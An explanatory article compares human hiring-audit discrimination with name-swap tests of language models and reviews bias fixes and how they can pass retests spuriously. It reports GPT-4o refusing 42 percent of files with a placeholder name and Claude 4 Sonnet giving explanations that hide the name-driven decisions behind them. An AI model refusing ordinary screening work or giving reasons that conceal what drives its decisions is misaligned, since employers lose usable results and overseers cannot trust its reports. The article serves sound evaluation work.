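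Within 30 days, employers had phoned, e-mailed or texted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap is 2.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.7 to 2.4.

Firms varied widely around this average. After removing the variation due to chance, Kline and colleagues estimated that the firms' gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth that discriminated least accounted for less than 5 percent. The estimated gap averaged 4.0 points among eight auto dealers and service firms, and 1.0 among five banks and credit companies. A model with a 2-point gap would therefore look fairer than recruiters at the auto dealers and service firms, but less fair than those at the banks and credit companies.

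The average gender gap was almost zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points because some firms favored men and others favored women.

The gap in human decisions also depends on the kind of job. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analyzed 36,880 applications they sent in 2016 and 2017 to 9,220 advertisements for new college graduates. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs and 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. The researchers think the gap is wider when employers rely on personal judgment than when they can check applicants against fixed criteria, such as a test or a certificate.

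To examine this, the researchers added credentials to some résumés at random. In jobs that leave less to judgment, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7. In jobs that leave more to judgment, these credentials did not narrow the gap. The researchers couldn't assign the jobs at random, so some other difference between the two kinds of job might explain the contrast.

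Kline and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of field experiments by Lincoln Quillian and three co-authors, which found no change over time in racial discrimination in hiring. In recent US experiments, it found, white applicants typically received 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants. The figure for the 108 large employers is only 9 percent, mostly because they contacted so many applicants. Their gap in percentage points, 2.1, is close to those in two slightly earlier experiments, 2.6 in one by John Nunley and colleagues (2015) and 2.4 in one by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018), so the lower percentage is not good evidence of a steep decline in discrimination. Large firms may also discriminate less than small ones, as a Canadian experiment found, in which case 2.1 points would understate the gap at a typical employer.

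### Fourteen models and a misquoted benchmark

Gao and colleagues drew names from the lists that Kline and colleagues had used and advertisements from a similar mix of firms. They write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points in favor of white names is larger than the human gap, which they give as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues reported a human gap of 2.1 points. The estimate closest to 1.6 in their article is for one reference group, men under 40 whose résumés listed no club, pronouns or associate degree.

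GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about the same as the employers' average gap of 2.1 points. It is a third larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues describe as the gap within the same employer and occupation. The 2.1-point average is the right benchmark because it already compares applicants for the same vacancies, since nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of Black and white names.

None of the 13 later models reproduced the human pattern. Seven clearly favored Black names, and the other six showed no gap that was significant after correction for the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favored women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

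The contrast with 2023 comes from one model, and post-training is an untested explanation for it. Release date can't be the whole explanation, because two models that Meta released within four months of each other in 2024 differed by more than GPT-3.5-turbo did from most of the later models. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear gap.

The researchers also report that models favoring Black names tend to favor women, which they take as a sign that one change in training caused both preferences. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is about 0.3, but it is close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo, so this evidence depends on the same model. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had the largest gap in favor of women and no clear racial gap.

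GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the advertisements and instructions were the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Until the cause is known, this model's gaps are hard to compare with those of other models or of people.

### Equal gaps at different acceptance rates

GPT-3.5-turbo and the 108 employers have nearly the same gap in percentage points, but the model accepted 91 percent of candidates and the employers contacted 24 percent. The table compares both with three other audits. The model's two rates and those for the 2015 and 2018 experiments are approximate because they are calculated from published gaps and averages.

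| Who decided | Yes to white names | Yes to Black names | Gap in points | How much more often white names got a yes | How much more often Black names got a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) | 9.7% | 6.5% | 3.2 | 50% | 4% |
| Employers, Agan and Starr (2018) | 12.8% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 23% | 3% |
| Employers, Nunley and colleagues (2015) | 17.9% | 15.3% | 2.6 | 17% | 3% |
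| The 108 large employers | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.1% | 89.9% | 2.1 | 2% | 27% |

GPT-3.5-turbo looks much fairer than the employers when we compare acceptances, but much worse when we compare rejections, because it turned away about 10 percent of candidates with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names. An employer that contacted 4 percent of white applicants and 2 percent of Black applicants would also have a gap of about 2 points, but its white applicants would be twice as likely to get a call.

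The gap in percentage points gives the number of opportunities lost per hundred applications. The ratio of acceptances shows how many times as many applications an applicant with the less favored name must send to get one callback, which matters most when callbacks are rare. The ratio of rejections is more useful for a tool that rejects only a few unsuitable candidates.

None of them shows whether the model or the recruiters respond more strongly to the name. One way to estimate this is to assume, as in the Heckman-Siegelman critique, that candidates' assessments follow a bell curve and those above a threshold get a yes. Suppose also that a Black name lowers every assessment by the same amount. A drop of about 0.07 standard deviations would produce the employers' two contact rates, while GPT-3.5-turbo's rates would require a drop of about 0.13, nearly twice as much. At the employers' contact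 rate, the larger drop would cause a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 2.

This estimate relies on the assumptions of a bell curve and equal spreads in the two groups, and Gao and colleagues' data can't confirm either. A researcher can avoid both assumptions by having the model score each candidate and setting the cutoff so that 24 percent pass, the same share as with the employers. The gap at that cutoff is a fairer comparison with the employers' gap of 2.1 points.

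### Race and gender together

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, came closer to a realistic pass rate. They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 kinds of entry-level job. As in many field audits, the résumés were unpaired, each with randomly drawn experience, education and skills and one randomly assigned name. A cutoff of 80 would pass about 35 percent of the candidates. The table compares each group with white men, after adjustment for the résumés' contents.

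| Group | Average score | Share passing at a cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.22 higher | 1.4 points higher |
| Black women | 0.38 higher | 1.7 points higher |
| Black men | 0.30 lower | 1.4 points lower |

A test of race alone would have found almost no gap, because Black candidates, averaged over men and women, scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, a difference that was not significant at the 5 percent level. That average combines a penalty of 0.30 points for Black men compared with white men and an advantage of 0.16 points for Black women compared with white women.

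Employers showed the opposite pattern in Kline and colleagues' audit, where a Black name reduced callbacks more for women than for men. The racial gap was 1.4 points larger among women, which implies gaps of roughly 2.8 points among women and 1.3 among men. A model could therefore match the employers' average racial gap while disadvantaging different people.

An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 also conflict with Gao and colleagues'. One test found that the model favored women, and the other that it favored men. Missing job descriptions probably don't explain the difference, because An and colleagues got similar results when they added a full job posting to the prompt. But one team asked for a score and the other for a yes or no, the résumés, names and acceptance rates also differed, and the teams may have used different releases of the model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice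 is a matter of concern* mentions two other résumé studies that used the same release of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither. A single test of GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence about how 2023 models treated applicants in general.

An and colleagues later tested four more models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b) and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below white men.

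That finding could be true even though Gao and colleagues found no significant advantage for white names in any model after GPT-3.5-turbo, because they reported racial gaps averaged over men and women. A penalty for Black men would disappear from that average if Black women had an equal advantage. Their gender test put names from all four groups on the same profiles, so they could settle the question by publishing the acceptance rate for each group.

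### Housing and lending

The evidence on models is thinner for housing and lending than for hiring. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations, including rental applications, mortgage applications and evictions. Because the two people's documents differed in content, Rozado presented each pair twice with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped, so the stronger document helped both groups equally.

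When the choice brought a benefit, such as a home or a loan, the models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time. The preference was statistically significant in every such situation, including rental and mortgage applications, except two medical ones. The documents stated the person's gender as well as their name. When they gave only the name, the figure fell to 54.1 percent. For harmful choices such as evictions, the models chose men and women about equally often.

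Ethnicity mattered much less. The models chose white candidates slightly less often for benefits, but the difference disappeared when the documents gave only names. These results average the rental and mortgage decisions with ten other situations, including organ transplants and newspaper articles. The average could hide a racial gap in lending, particularly if another situation had a gap in the opposite direction.

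Vohra and Ravikiran's credit-file ratings, with their very small and uncertain advantage for Black names, are more direct evidence on race in lending.

Neither test has a close human counterpart. Rozado's models had to choose one of two applicants, while a landlord in an e-mail audit can answer both or neither. The 12.8-point difference between women's and men's selection rates therefore can't be compared with figures such as the 8-point gap in Airbnb hosts' acceptances. Vohra and Ravikiran's result has no comparable human figure either, because no audit has asked loan officers to rate credit files from 1 to 5 while unaware they were being studied.

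The tests also leave out much of what housing testers recorded, such as how many homes an agent mentioned. A researcher could measure this in a model by having it answer inquiries as a leasing agent with a fixed list of vacancies and counting how many it mentions to each renter. The result would be in the same units as the human studies.

### Many employers or one shared model

Many employers might use the same model, so its gap can affect applicants differently from an equal gap averaged over many separate recruiters.

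Suppose someone applies for ten similar jobs, and each employer decides independently at the contact rates in Kline and colleagues' audit. About 5.6 percent of applicants with white names and 7.3 percent of those with Black names would hear from no employer. Now suppose that all ten employers use one model with the same prompt, that it always gives the same applicant the same answer, and that it accepts applicants at the same rates as the employers in the audit. Then 74.9 percent of applicants with white names and 77.0 percent of those with Black names would hear from no employer.

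The gap between the groups hardly changes, but far more people in both groups are shut out. The example is extreme because real employers' jobs and prompts differ, and some would choose other models. Still, an applicant whom one recruiter rejects because of a name can apply elsewhere, which is less likely to work if employers share a model. Even with human recruiters, applying elsewhere has limits because applicants don't know which employers to avoid. Kline and colleagues suspect that both the public and the companies themselves would be surprised to learn which firms discriminate.

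Some of the decisions in their audit may already have involved shared software. Of the 108 firms, 83 ran their hiring websites through outside providers, which often advertise automated screening. The racial gap varied little between these platforms, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points compared with 1.9 between firms, so platforms explain about 10 percent of the variation between firms. (The article gives 0.1 percent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Software was probably not the main reason some firms discriminated more than others. But the audit measured what companies did, including any effect of their software, so the 2.1-point gap isn't strictly a gap in human judgment.

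A shared model's gap is much easier to measure than an employer's. Even with up to 1,000 applications per firm, Kline and colleagues could identify only 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants while keeping the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent. The standard errors of those firms' gaps ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues' standard error for GPT-3.5-turbo was about 0.16 points, although it covers only one prompt.

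Measuring one model's gap precisely still doesn't show how many people it affects. VoxDev's article estimates that the gaps in GPT-3.5's scores could affect about 150,000 Black men and 820,000 white women in entry-level jobs. That calculation applies one model's results at one cutoff to the whole entry-level workforce. A realistic estimate would require data on which models employers use, with what prompts and at what pass rates.

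### From a first screen to a job

Gao and colleagues let the models accept any number of candidates. A recruiter with time for only five phone calls has to pass over good candidates, and a slight preference may decide which ones. For some of the newer models, the researchers also turned off the reasoning that normally precedes an answer, though an employer might leave it on.

Recruiters may discriminate in a way that a model can't, by reading minority applicants' résumés less closely. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which employers in selective labor markets paid less attention to minority applicants. This inattention may explain part of the human gap. A model receives the whole résumé every time, though it may still weigh the same details differently under different names.

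Audits can also miss discrimination later in the hiring process. Kline and colleagues note this limit and cite a 2020 study by Quillian and two co-authors that found substantial further racial discrimination after the callback. A name-swap test measures an even earlier decision if a recruiter still has to review the candidates the model accepts.

Suppose an employer uses Llama-3.1-8B for the first screen, and a recruiter then contacts those who pass at the rates in Kline and colleagues' audit. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model accepted about 43.5 percent of candidates with Black names and 40.5 percent of those with white names.

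| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the model | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Contacted by the recruiter, of those accepted | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Contacted, of all applicants | 10.2% | 10.0% |

The model's 3-point gap in favor of Black names almost exactly offsets the recruiter's preference for white names, so neither gap alone would predict the result. If the model had shown no gap, applicants with white names would have received 9 percent more contacts than applicants with Black names, as they did from the employers in the audit.

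Real recruiters would probably contact more of the candidates who passed a screen, and their preferences might change once they saw the model's recommendation. An employer can measure the combined effect by randomly assigning names to fictitious applications, then sending some through the model and the recruiter and others to the recruiter alone. Comparing the final contact rates would show whether adding the model widens or narrows the gap. Someone outside the hiring team would need to run the experiment, because recruiters who know about it may treat the applications differently.

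## Judging whether a fix removed the bias or only passed the test

A *mitigation*, or fix, is a change to the prompt, input, model or training that aims to reduce a measured disparity. Repeating a name-swap test after a fix shows whether the gap has closed for the names and prompts in that test. The fix is *superficial* if the gap closes there but persists when applicants reveal their group in another way, when the prompt describes a real company, or when the model does a different task. For example, a tool that no longer favors Emily over Lakisha may still treat applicants differently when their colleges suggest their race.

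### Removing names

The simplest fix is to remove the name before the model reads the file. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tried this with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and put 12 women's and 12 men's names on each. The models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 and gave those with women's names 0.16 points more on average. When the researchers used a program to replace every name with the same placeholder, the advantage almost disappeared.

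This result was certain in advance because the versions of each résumé differed only in the name, and without it the model received the same text twice. As the researchers point out, any remaining gap is noise. Even at temperature zero, 17 percent of the identical pairs got different scores. Any tool that never receives names will pass a name-swap test for the same reason.

The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42 percent of the files that contained it, apparently because of the model's safety filter. An employer using the two together would have had no score for about two in five applicants.

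Real applicants' files contain many signs of race and gender besides names and pronouns. An applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, for example, or speak a dialect common in one ethnic group. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the Texas teachers' files barely changed the impact ratios. They also tested how well race and gender could still be predicted from the redacted files. They converted each résumé and interview transcript into a list of 256 numbers representing its content, and trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from those numbers. Its predictions for new applicants were less accurate than with unredacted files but still quite accurate. The information was therefore still available, though the hiring model may not have used it.

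Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether such details change decisions. They had a model write a résumé without a name for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, and kept the experience and qualifications the same.

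All 18 models tested could identify the intended ethnicity from languages and the intended gender from activities and hobbies. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. When the models compared each résumé with a version that lacked the extra section, the win rates of the most and least favored groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually ranked highest, and Indian candidates ranked lowest.

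The best and worst of eight groups will always differ somewhat by chance, but the models largely agreed on the order, which noise in each model's answers would not produce. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and real résumés probably reveal less, so the gaps do not estimate discrimination against real applicants.

### When a remaining difference is bias

If one group still does worse after the names are removed, the model may be penalizing other signs of group membership, or a smaller share of that group may be qualified for the job. An adverse impact ratio alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

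Suppose a job requires a certificate that 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants hold. A tool that selects all certificate holders and no one else has an adverse impact ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, even though it treats all certificate holders alike. A second tool selects the same white applicants but only 42 percent of Black applicants, all of them certificate holders. Its ratio is 0.70, and it rejects 16 percent of Black certificate holders but no white ones. The certificate requirement can't explain those rejections, which could reflect bias or some other qualification. Whether the job needs the certificate is a separate question.

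The details in Tan and colleagues' résumés are harder to classify, because membership of a robotics club may suggest both that the applicant is male and that he has technical skills. The researchers give two reasons to think job relevance doesn't explain all of the gaps. First, the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. Second, when only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models, although none of the advertisements required a particular language.

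The language result is weaker evidence than it seems. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might value Mandarin without asking for it. A cleaner test would compare details that are equally useful for the job but suggest different groups, such as handing out food at a temple or at a mosque.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction is easy to add and leaves the file intact. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, found that some instructions worked well on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model. They asked the model for a yes or no on 70 kinds of decision, including job offers, mortgages and visas, and varied the person's age, race and gender. They measured discrimination as the difference between the log-odds of a yes for each person and for a 60-year-old white man. If the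 model would accept him half the time, a score of 1 means it would accept the other person 73 percent of the time.

With race and gender stated outright and no fix in place, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored older people. Two additions to the prompt worked especially well: a statement that discrimination was illegal, and an explanation that a technical quirk had left personal characteristics in the profile, with a request to decide as if they had been removed. Both brought the average score down to about 0.15, which raises a 50 percent chance of a yes to about 54 percent.

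The researchers also checked that the model still made much the same decisions, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also show no discrimination. Its decisions with and without these instructions had a correlation of about 0.92. This was good evidence that the instructions worked on those prompts, but the profiles were only a paragraph long, and the researchers warned that résumés might give different results.

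Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested longer prompts. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt, one of them from Tamkin and colleagues. With a short prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 points or less.

The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The largest gap in the study, averaged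 over the four instructions, was 12 points. Every gap favored Black candidates over white ones, or women over men.

Meta's page included statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favor minorities. Removing those statements made little difference, and gaps in the same direction also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The longer prompts also made the models stricter, which can widen a gap by itself. Mistral accepted about 87 percent of candidates with the short prompt and 40 percent with the realistic one. In the bell-curve model of hiring from the section on deciding what to test, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at 87 percent acceptance would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40 percent. Strictness therefore explains only a small part of the rise to 11 points.

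In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, stood for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory stood for white ones. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names would have left this gap in place.

The models' written explanations didn't reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, describing the candidate's military technology skills as transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker and gave the military background as one reason. Some of the 63 changes may have been noise, but noise can't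 explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 points in that test.

Other studies also found that instructions had little effect. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but the advantage for women's names fell only from 0.16 points to 0.14. The confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.07 points, so the instruction could have removed as much as two-fifths of the advantage. They tried only one wording of the instruction. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination, but the gaps they had already found persisted.

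Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tried several debiasing prompts on other tasks, such as deciding which of two workers a pronoun refers to. None worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They found that a model's gender associations for 40 occupations kept almost the same pattern, with a correlation of at least 0.94, whether the model was completing ordinary text or answering a multiple-choice prompt. The strength of the associations could still change a lot, and in Llama 3 70B it fell by more than half.

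### When the model stops judging candidates

A gap can close because the model has become useless for the task. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short profiles of applicants for jobs and university places. Each model accepted or rejected every profile under Asian, Black, Latino and white names. The paper's BiasScore is the standard deviation of a profile's four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

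The table shows Gemma's hiring decisions. The acceptance rates come from the original rate and the changes that Nguyen and Tan report.

| Sentence added to the prompt | BiasScore | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | 44% |
| Do not discriminate, because it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | 28% |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision | 0.0 | 0% |
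| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 0.0 | 0% |

Two of the instructions more than doubled Gemma's bias, and the other two produced a perfect score because Gemma rejected everyone. Telling Llama not to discriminate cut its BiasScore in hiring from 26.8 to 1.8, but Llama then accepted nearly all the candidates. The same instruction might work better on a larger model, but these results show that a gap of zero means little unless the acceptance rate is also known.

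A model can also avoid showing bias by answering "unknown". Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested this with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In some questions, the text omits which of two people did something, so "unknown" is correct, while in others it includes the answer. After the researchers added a short debiasing phrase, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 36 to 90 percent on the first kind but fell from 77 to 17 percent on the second, mostly because it now chose "unknown". Its bias scores improved on both kinds, because the score for questions with a stated answer excludes "unknown" responses.

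A hiring tool could fail in a similar way by giving nearly everyone a 3 out of 5 or asking for more information. Both versions of a matched file would then get the same result, and the employer would learn nothing about the candidates.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender that the model uses while it processes the text. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that moving along the direction makes the representation more typical of one group and less typical of another. The fix, called *affine concept editing*, finds such a direction and moves every file to the same neutral point on it. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

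1. Run the model on short profiles of white and Black people and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2.
4. When the model reads a new file, replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

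The quantity v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the white average lies at 5 and the Black average at 1, so b, the midpoint, is 3. If a file with the name Emily lies at 4.6, the edit moves it back by 1.6 to 3. If the same file with the name Lakisha lies at 1.2, the edit moves it forward by 1.8, also to 3. The edit changes nothing at right angles to u. The researchers did the same for gender. They moved files to the midpoint because the simpler edit of setting the position to zero severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

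With the edit, gaps in the realistic prompts were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short artificial profiles, but the edit worked on real résumés and with different companies' descriptions. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though they hadn't used colleges to find the race direction. This is good evidence that the fix was more than superficial. The college result also supports their view that the models had inferred race from the colleges, and weakens the alternative that the models were responding only to prestige or location.

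The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It hardly changed acceptance rates with the short prompt, but with the realistic prompt it raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5 to 67.0 percent.

Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this change. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to match the higher one lifts the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing a gender gap of that size the same way would add another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient toward everyone. Employers who use a model through a provider's service also can't make such an edit themselves, because they can't access its activations.

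Nguyen and Tan found that an edit to a model's internals may not carry over to a new prompt. They searched Gemma's activations for a subspace (a set of directions) that represents race, training on pairs of applicants until copying that part of the activations from one applicant to the other changed the decision as swapping their names would. The best subspace matched the effect of a name swap up to 85 percent of the time. Replacing each applicant's race information with the average over all races cut Gemma's BiasScore by 57 percent in university admissions and 38 percent in hiring, and raised acceptance rates by 5 points or less.

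They next applied a subspace learned from admissions to other prompts. It worked in hiring, reducing the BiasScore from 7.3 to 2.7. When they put the admissions profile in a bulleted list, the BiasScore fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma now accepted about 4 percent of applicants instead of 41 percent. The list may not have been the only cause of the drop in acceptances, since the new prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20 percent instead of 1 percent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced the BiasScore from 22.3 to 4.8. But averaging all activations at that layer, including those unrelated to race, reduced it to 5.1, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the race subspace specifically.

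The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one edit carried over better than the other. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and edited them at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and edited only the last token at one layer. Developers therefore have to test an edit on the model and prompt they plan to use.

### When reducing one bias worsens another

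In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four kinds of fix to ten small models. Each fix targeted bias about race, religion, gender or profession, and the researchers then measured bias in all four categories. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype. Their main score also falls if the model assigns higher probabilities to irrelevant sentences than to relevant ones.

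The fixes significantly improved the score for the targeted bias in 20.6 percent of cases. They significantly worsened 31.5 percent of the scores for other biases. The score combines bias with general language ability, so some of that decline came from damage to the models' language ability. The results for religion rest on only 78 examples, and preferring a stereotyped sentence is very different from rejecting a job applicant. The study gives reason to check for such side effects in hiring, but it can't show how common they are there.

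*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, suggests that training can move different biases in opposite directions. The models favored women and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. Alignment, a form of post-training, shifted the models' internal representation of disability toward lower chances of being hired and those of race and gender toward higher chances. A developer who checked only race and gender would have missed the penalty for disability.

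A fix can also have side effects within the group it targets. In An and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, described in the previous section, Black men scored lower than white men and Black women scored higher. Raising all Black candidates' scores slightly would have closed the small average gap between Black and white candidates, but increased Black women's advantage and left most of Black men's penalty. A retest should therefore report results for each combination of race and gender, and include groups that the fix didn't target.

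### Checks that tell the cases apart

The table shows invented results for a tool before and after five fixes. The gaps are in percentage points, and the company prompt uses new names. A strong file has every qualification for the job, and a weak file lacks an essential one.

| Fix | Gap, tested names | Gap, new names | Gap, college as the cue | Gap, company prompt | Strong files accepted | Weak files accepted |
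|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| Training on the tested names | 0 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| Removing names | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Instruction that works only in short prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 80% | 20% |
| Instruction that makes the model lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 97% |
| Successful fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

All five fixes pass the original test. Testing with new names exposes the fix that developers tuned to a particular list, a risk that grows if they keep reusing the same test. Using the college as the cue reveals the bias that remains after names are removed, and testing with the company prompt exposes the instruction that works only in short prompts. The lenient model shows no gap in any of these tests, but it accepts almost every candidate who can't do the job.

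A fix that only makes the tool more lenient can seem to remove most of the bias, even if the tool still rejects some people. In the bell-curve model, the same preference produces a gap of about 8 points when the tool accepts half the candidates, but only 1.4 points when it accepts 97 percent. If the tool gives scores, the researcher can compare the gaps before and after the fix at the same pass rate.

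Checking accuracy requires some applications with a clear right answer. For example, the researcher can remove a required license from a strong application and check that the model's score falls. The drop should be about the same size before and after the fix, and the same under every name. An employer with records of how past hires performed can also check whether the scores predict performance as well as they did before the fix, although those records cover only the people it hired.

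Researchers should also test the change in the gap by running the same files before and after the fix and calculating how much each file's gap changed. A gap that was statistically significant before the fix and isn't afterward may hardly have changed. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference for women's names at first but a significant one after it was instructed to ignore gender. The standardized preference rose only from 0.07 to 0.13, and the two confidence intervals overlapped for most of their length, so these results don't show that the instruction caused the bias.

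## Testing again after each fix

A developer who finds a gap will usually try a fix, repeat the test, and try another fix if the gap remains. Even an honest developer can end up with a fix that does nothing, because if they test enough fixes, one will eventually pass by chance.

### How a useless fix can pass

Suppose a screening tool favors white names by 2 percentage points and none of the developer's fixes changes this. Each test has a standard error of 0.5 points, which takes about 2,300 matched pairs if they are discordant as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's were. The developer accepts a fix if the measured gap isn't statistically significant, meaning it is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 0.98 points.

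For a useless fix to pass, chance has to lower the measured gap from 2 points to below 0.98, a drop of 2.04 standard errors. The probability of that is

Φ(−2.04) ≈ 0.0207

or about 2 percent. If the developer tests 20 useless fixes, each on new files, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)²⁰ ≈ 0.34

The developer therefore has about a one in three chance of finding a fix that seems to work. The measured gap after such a fix averages about 0.8 points, so the fix appears to have removed 60 percent of the bias.

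The size of the test matters even more than the number of attempts:

| Matched pairs per test | Standard error | One useless fix passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 point | 48% | Almost always |
| 2,300 | 0.5 points | 2% | 34% |
| 9,200 | 0.25 points | Almost never | Almost never |

The first row shows that the pass rule gives an advantage to developers who run small tests. An equivalence test removes this advantage. Suppose a fix passes only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies within 1 point of zero. With 2,300 pairs, at least one of 20 useless fixes would pass only about 0.3 percent of the time. But a fix that closed the gap completely would pass only 28 percent of the time, so the developer would need a larger test. With 9,200 pairs, the same fix would pass 98 percent of the time.

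The 34 percent figure applies if the developer uses new files for every test. If the developer reuses files and the useless fixes leave the model's answers unchanged, all 20 tests give the same result and the chance of a false pass stays at 2 percent. Most useless fixes probably change some answers at random, which puts the chance between 2 and 34 percent. Reusing files also makes a lucky pass harder to discover, because the fix will probably pass again on the same files.

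### Luck and tuning to the test

A fix can also pass because the developer trained the model on the test's own names. The model then learns to treat Emily and Lakisha alike, so the gap between those names really has closed, and more testing with them won't find one. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, that a researcher would measure in each case.

| Fix | Original test | Same names, new files | New names, new files |
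|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, passed by luck | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained on the test's names | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Works for all names | 0 | 0 | 0 |

New files are enough to expose the lucky fix, but only new names expose the one trained on the test.

Developers can tune a fix to a test even without training the model on it. Suppose someone rewrites an instruction 50 times, each time keeping the changes that narrowed the gap. The final wording may work for the ten names in the test but few others. Computer scientists call this *adaptive overfitting*, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

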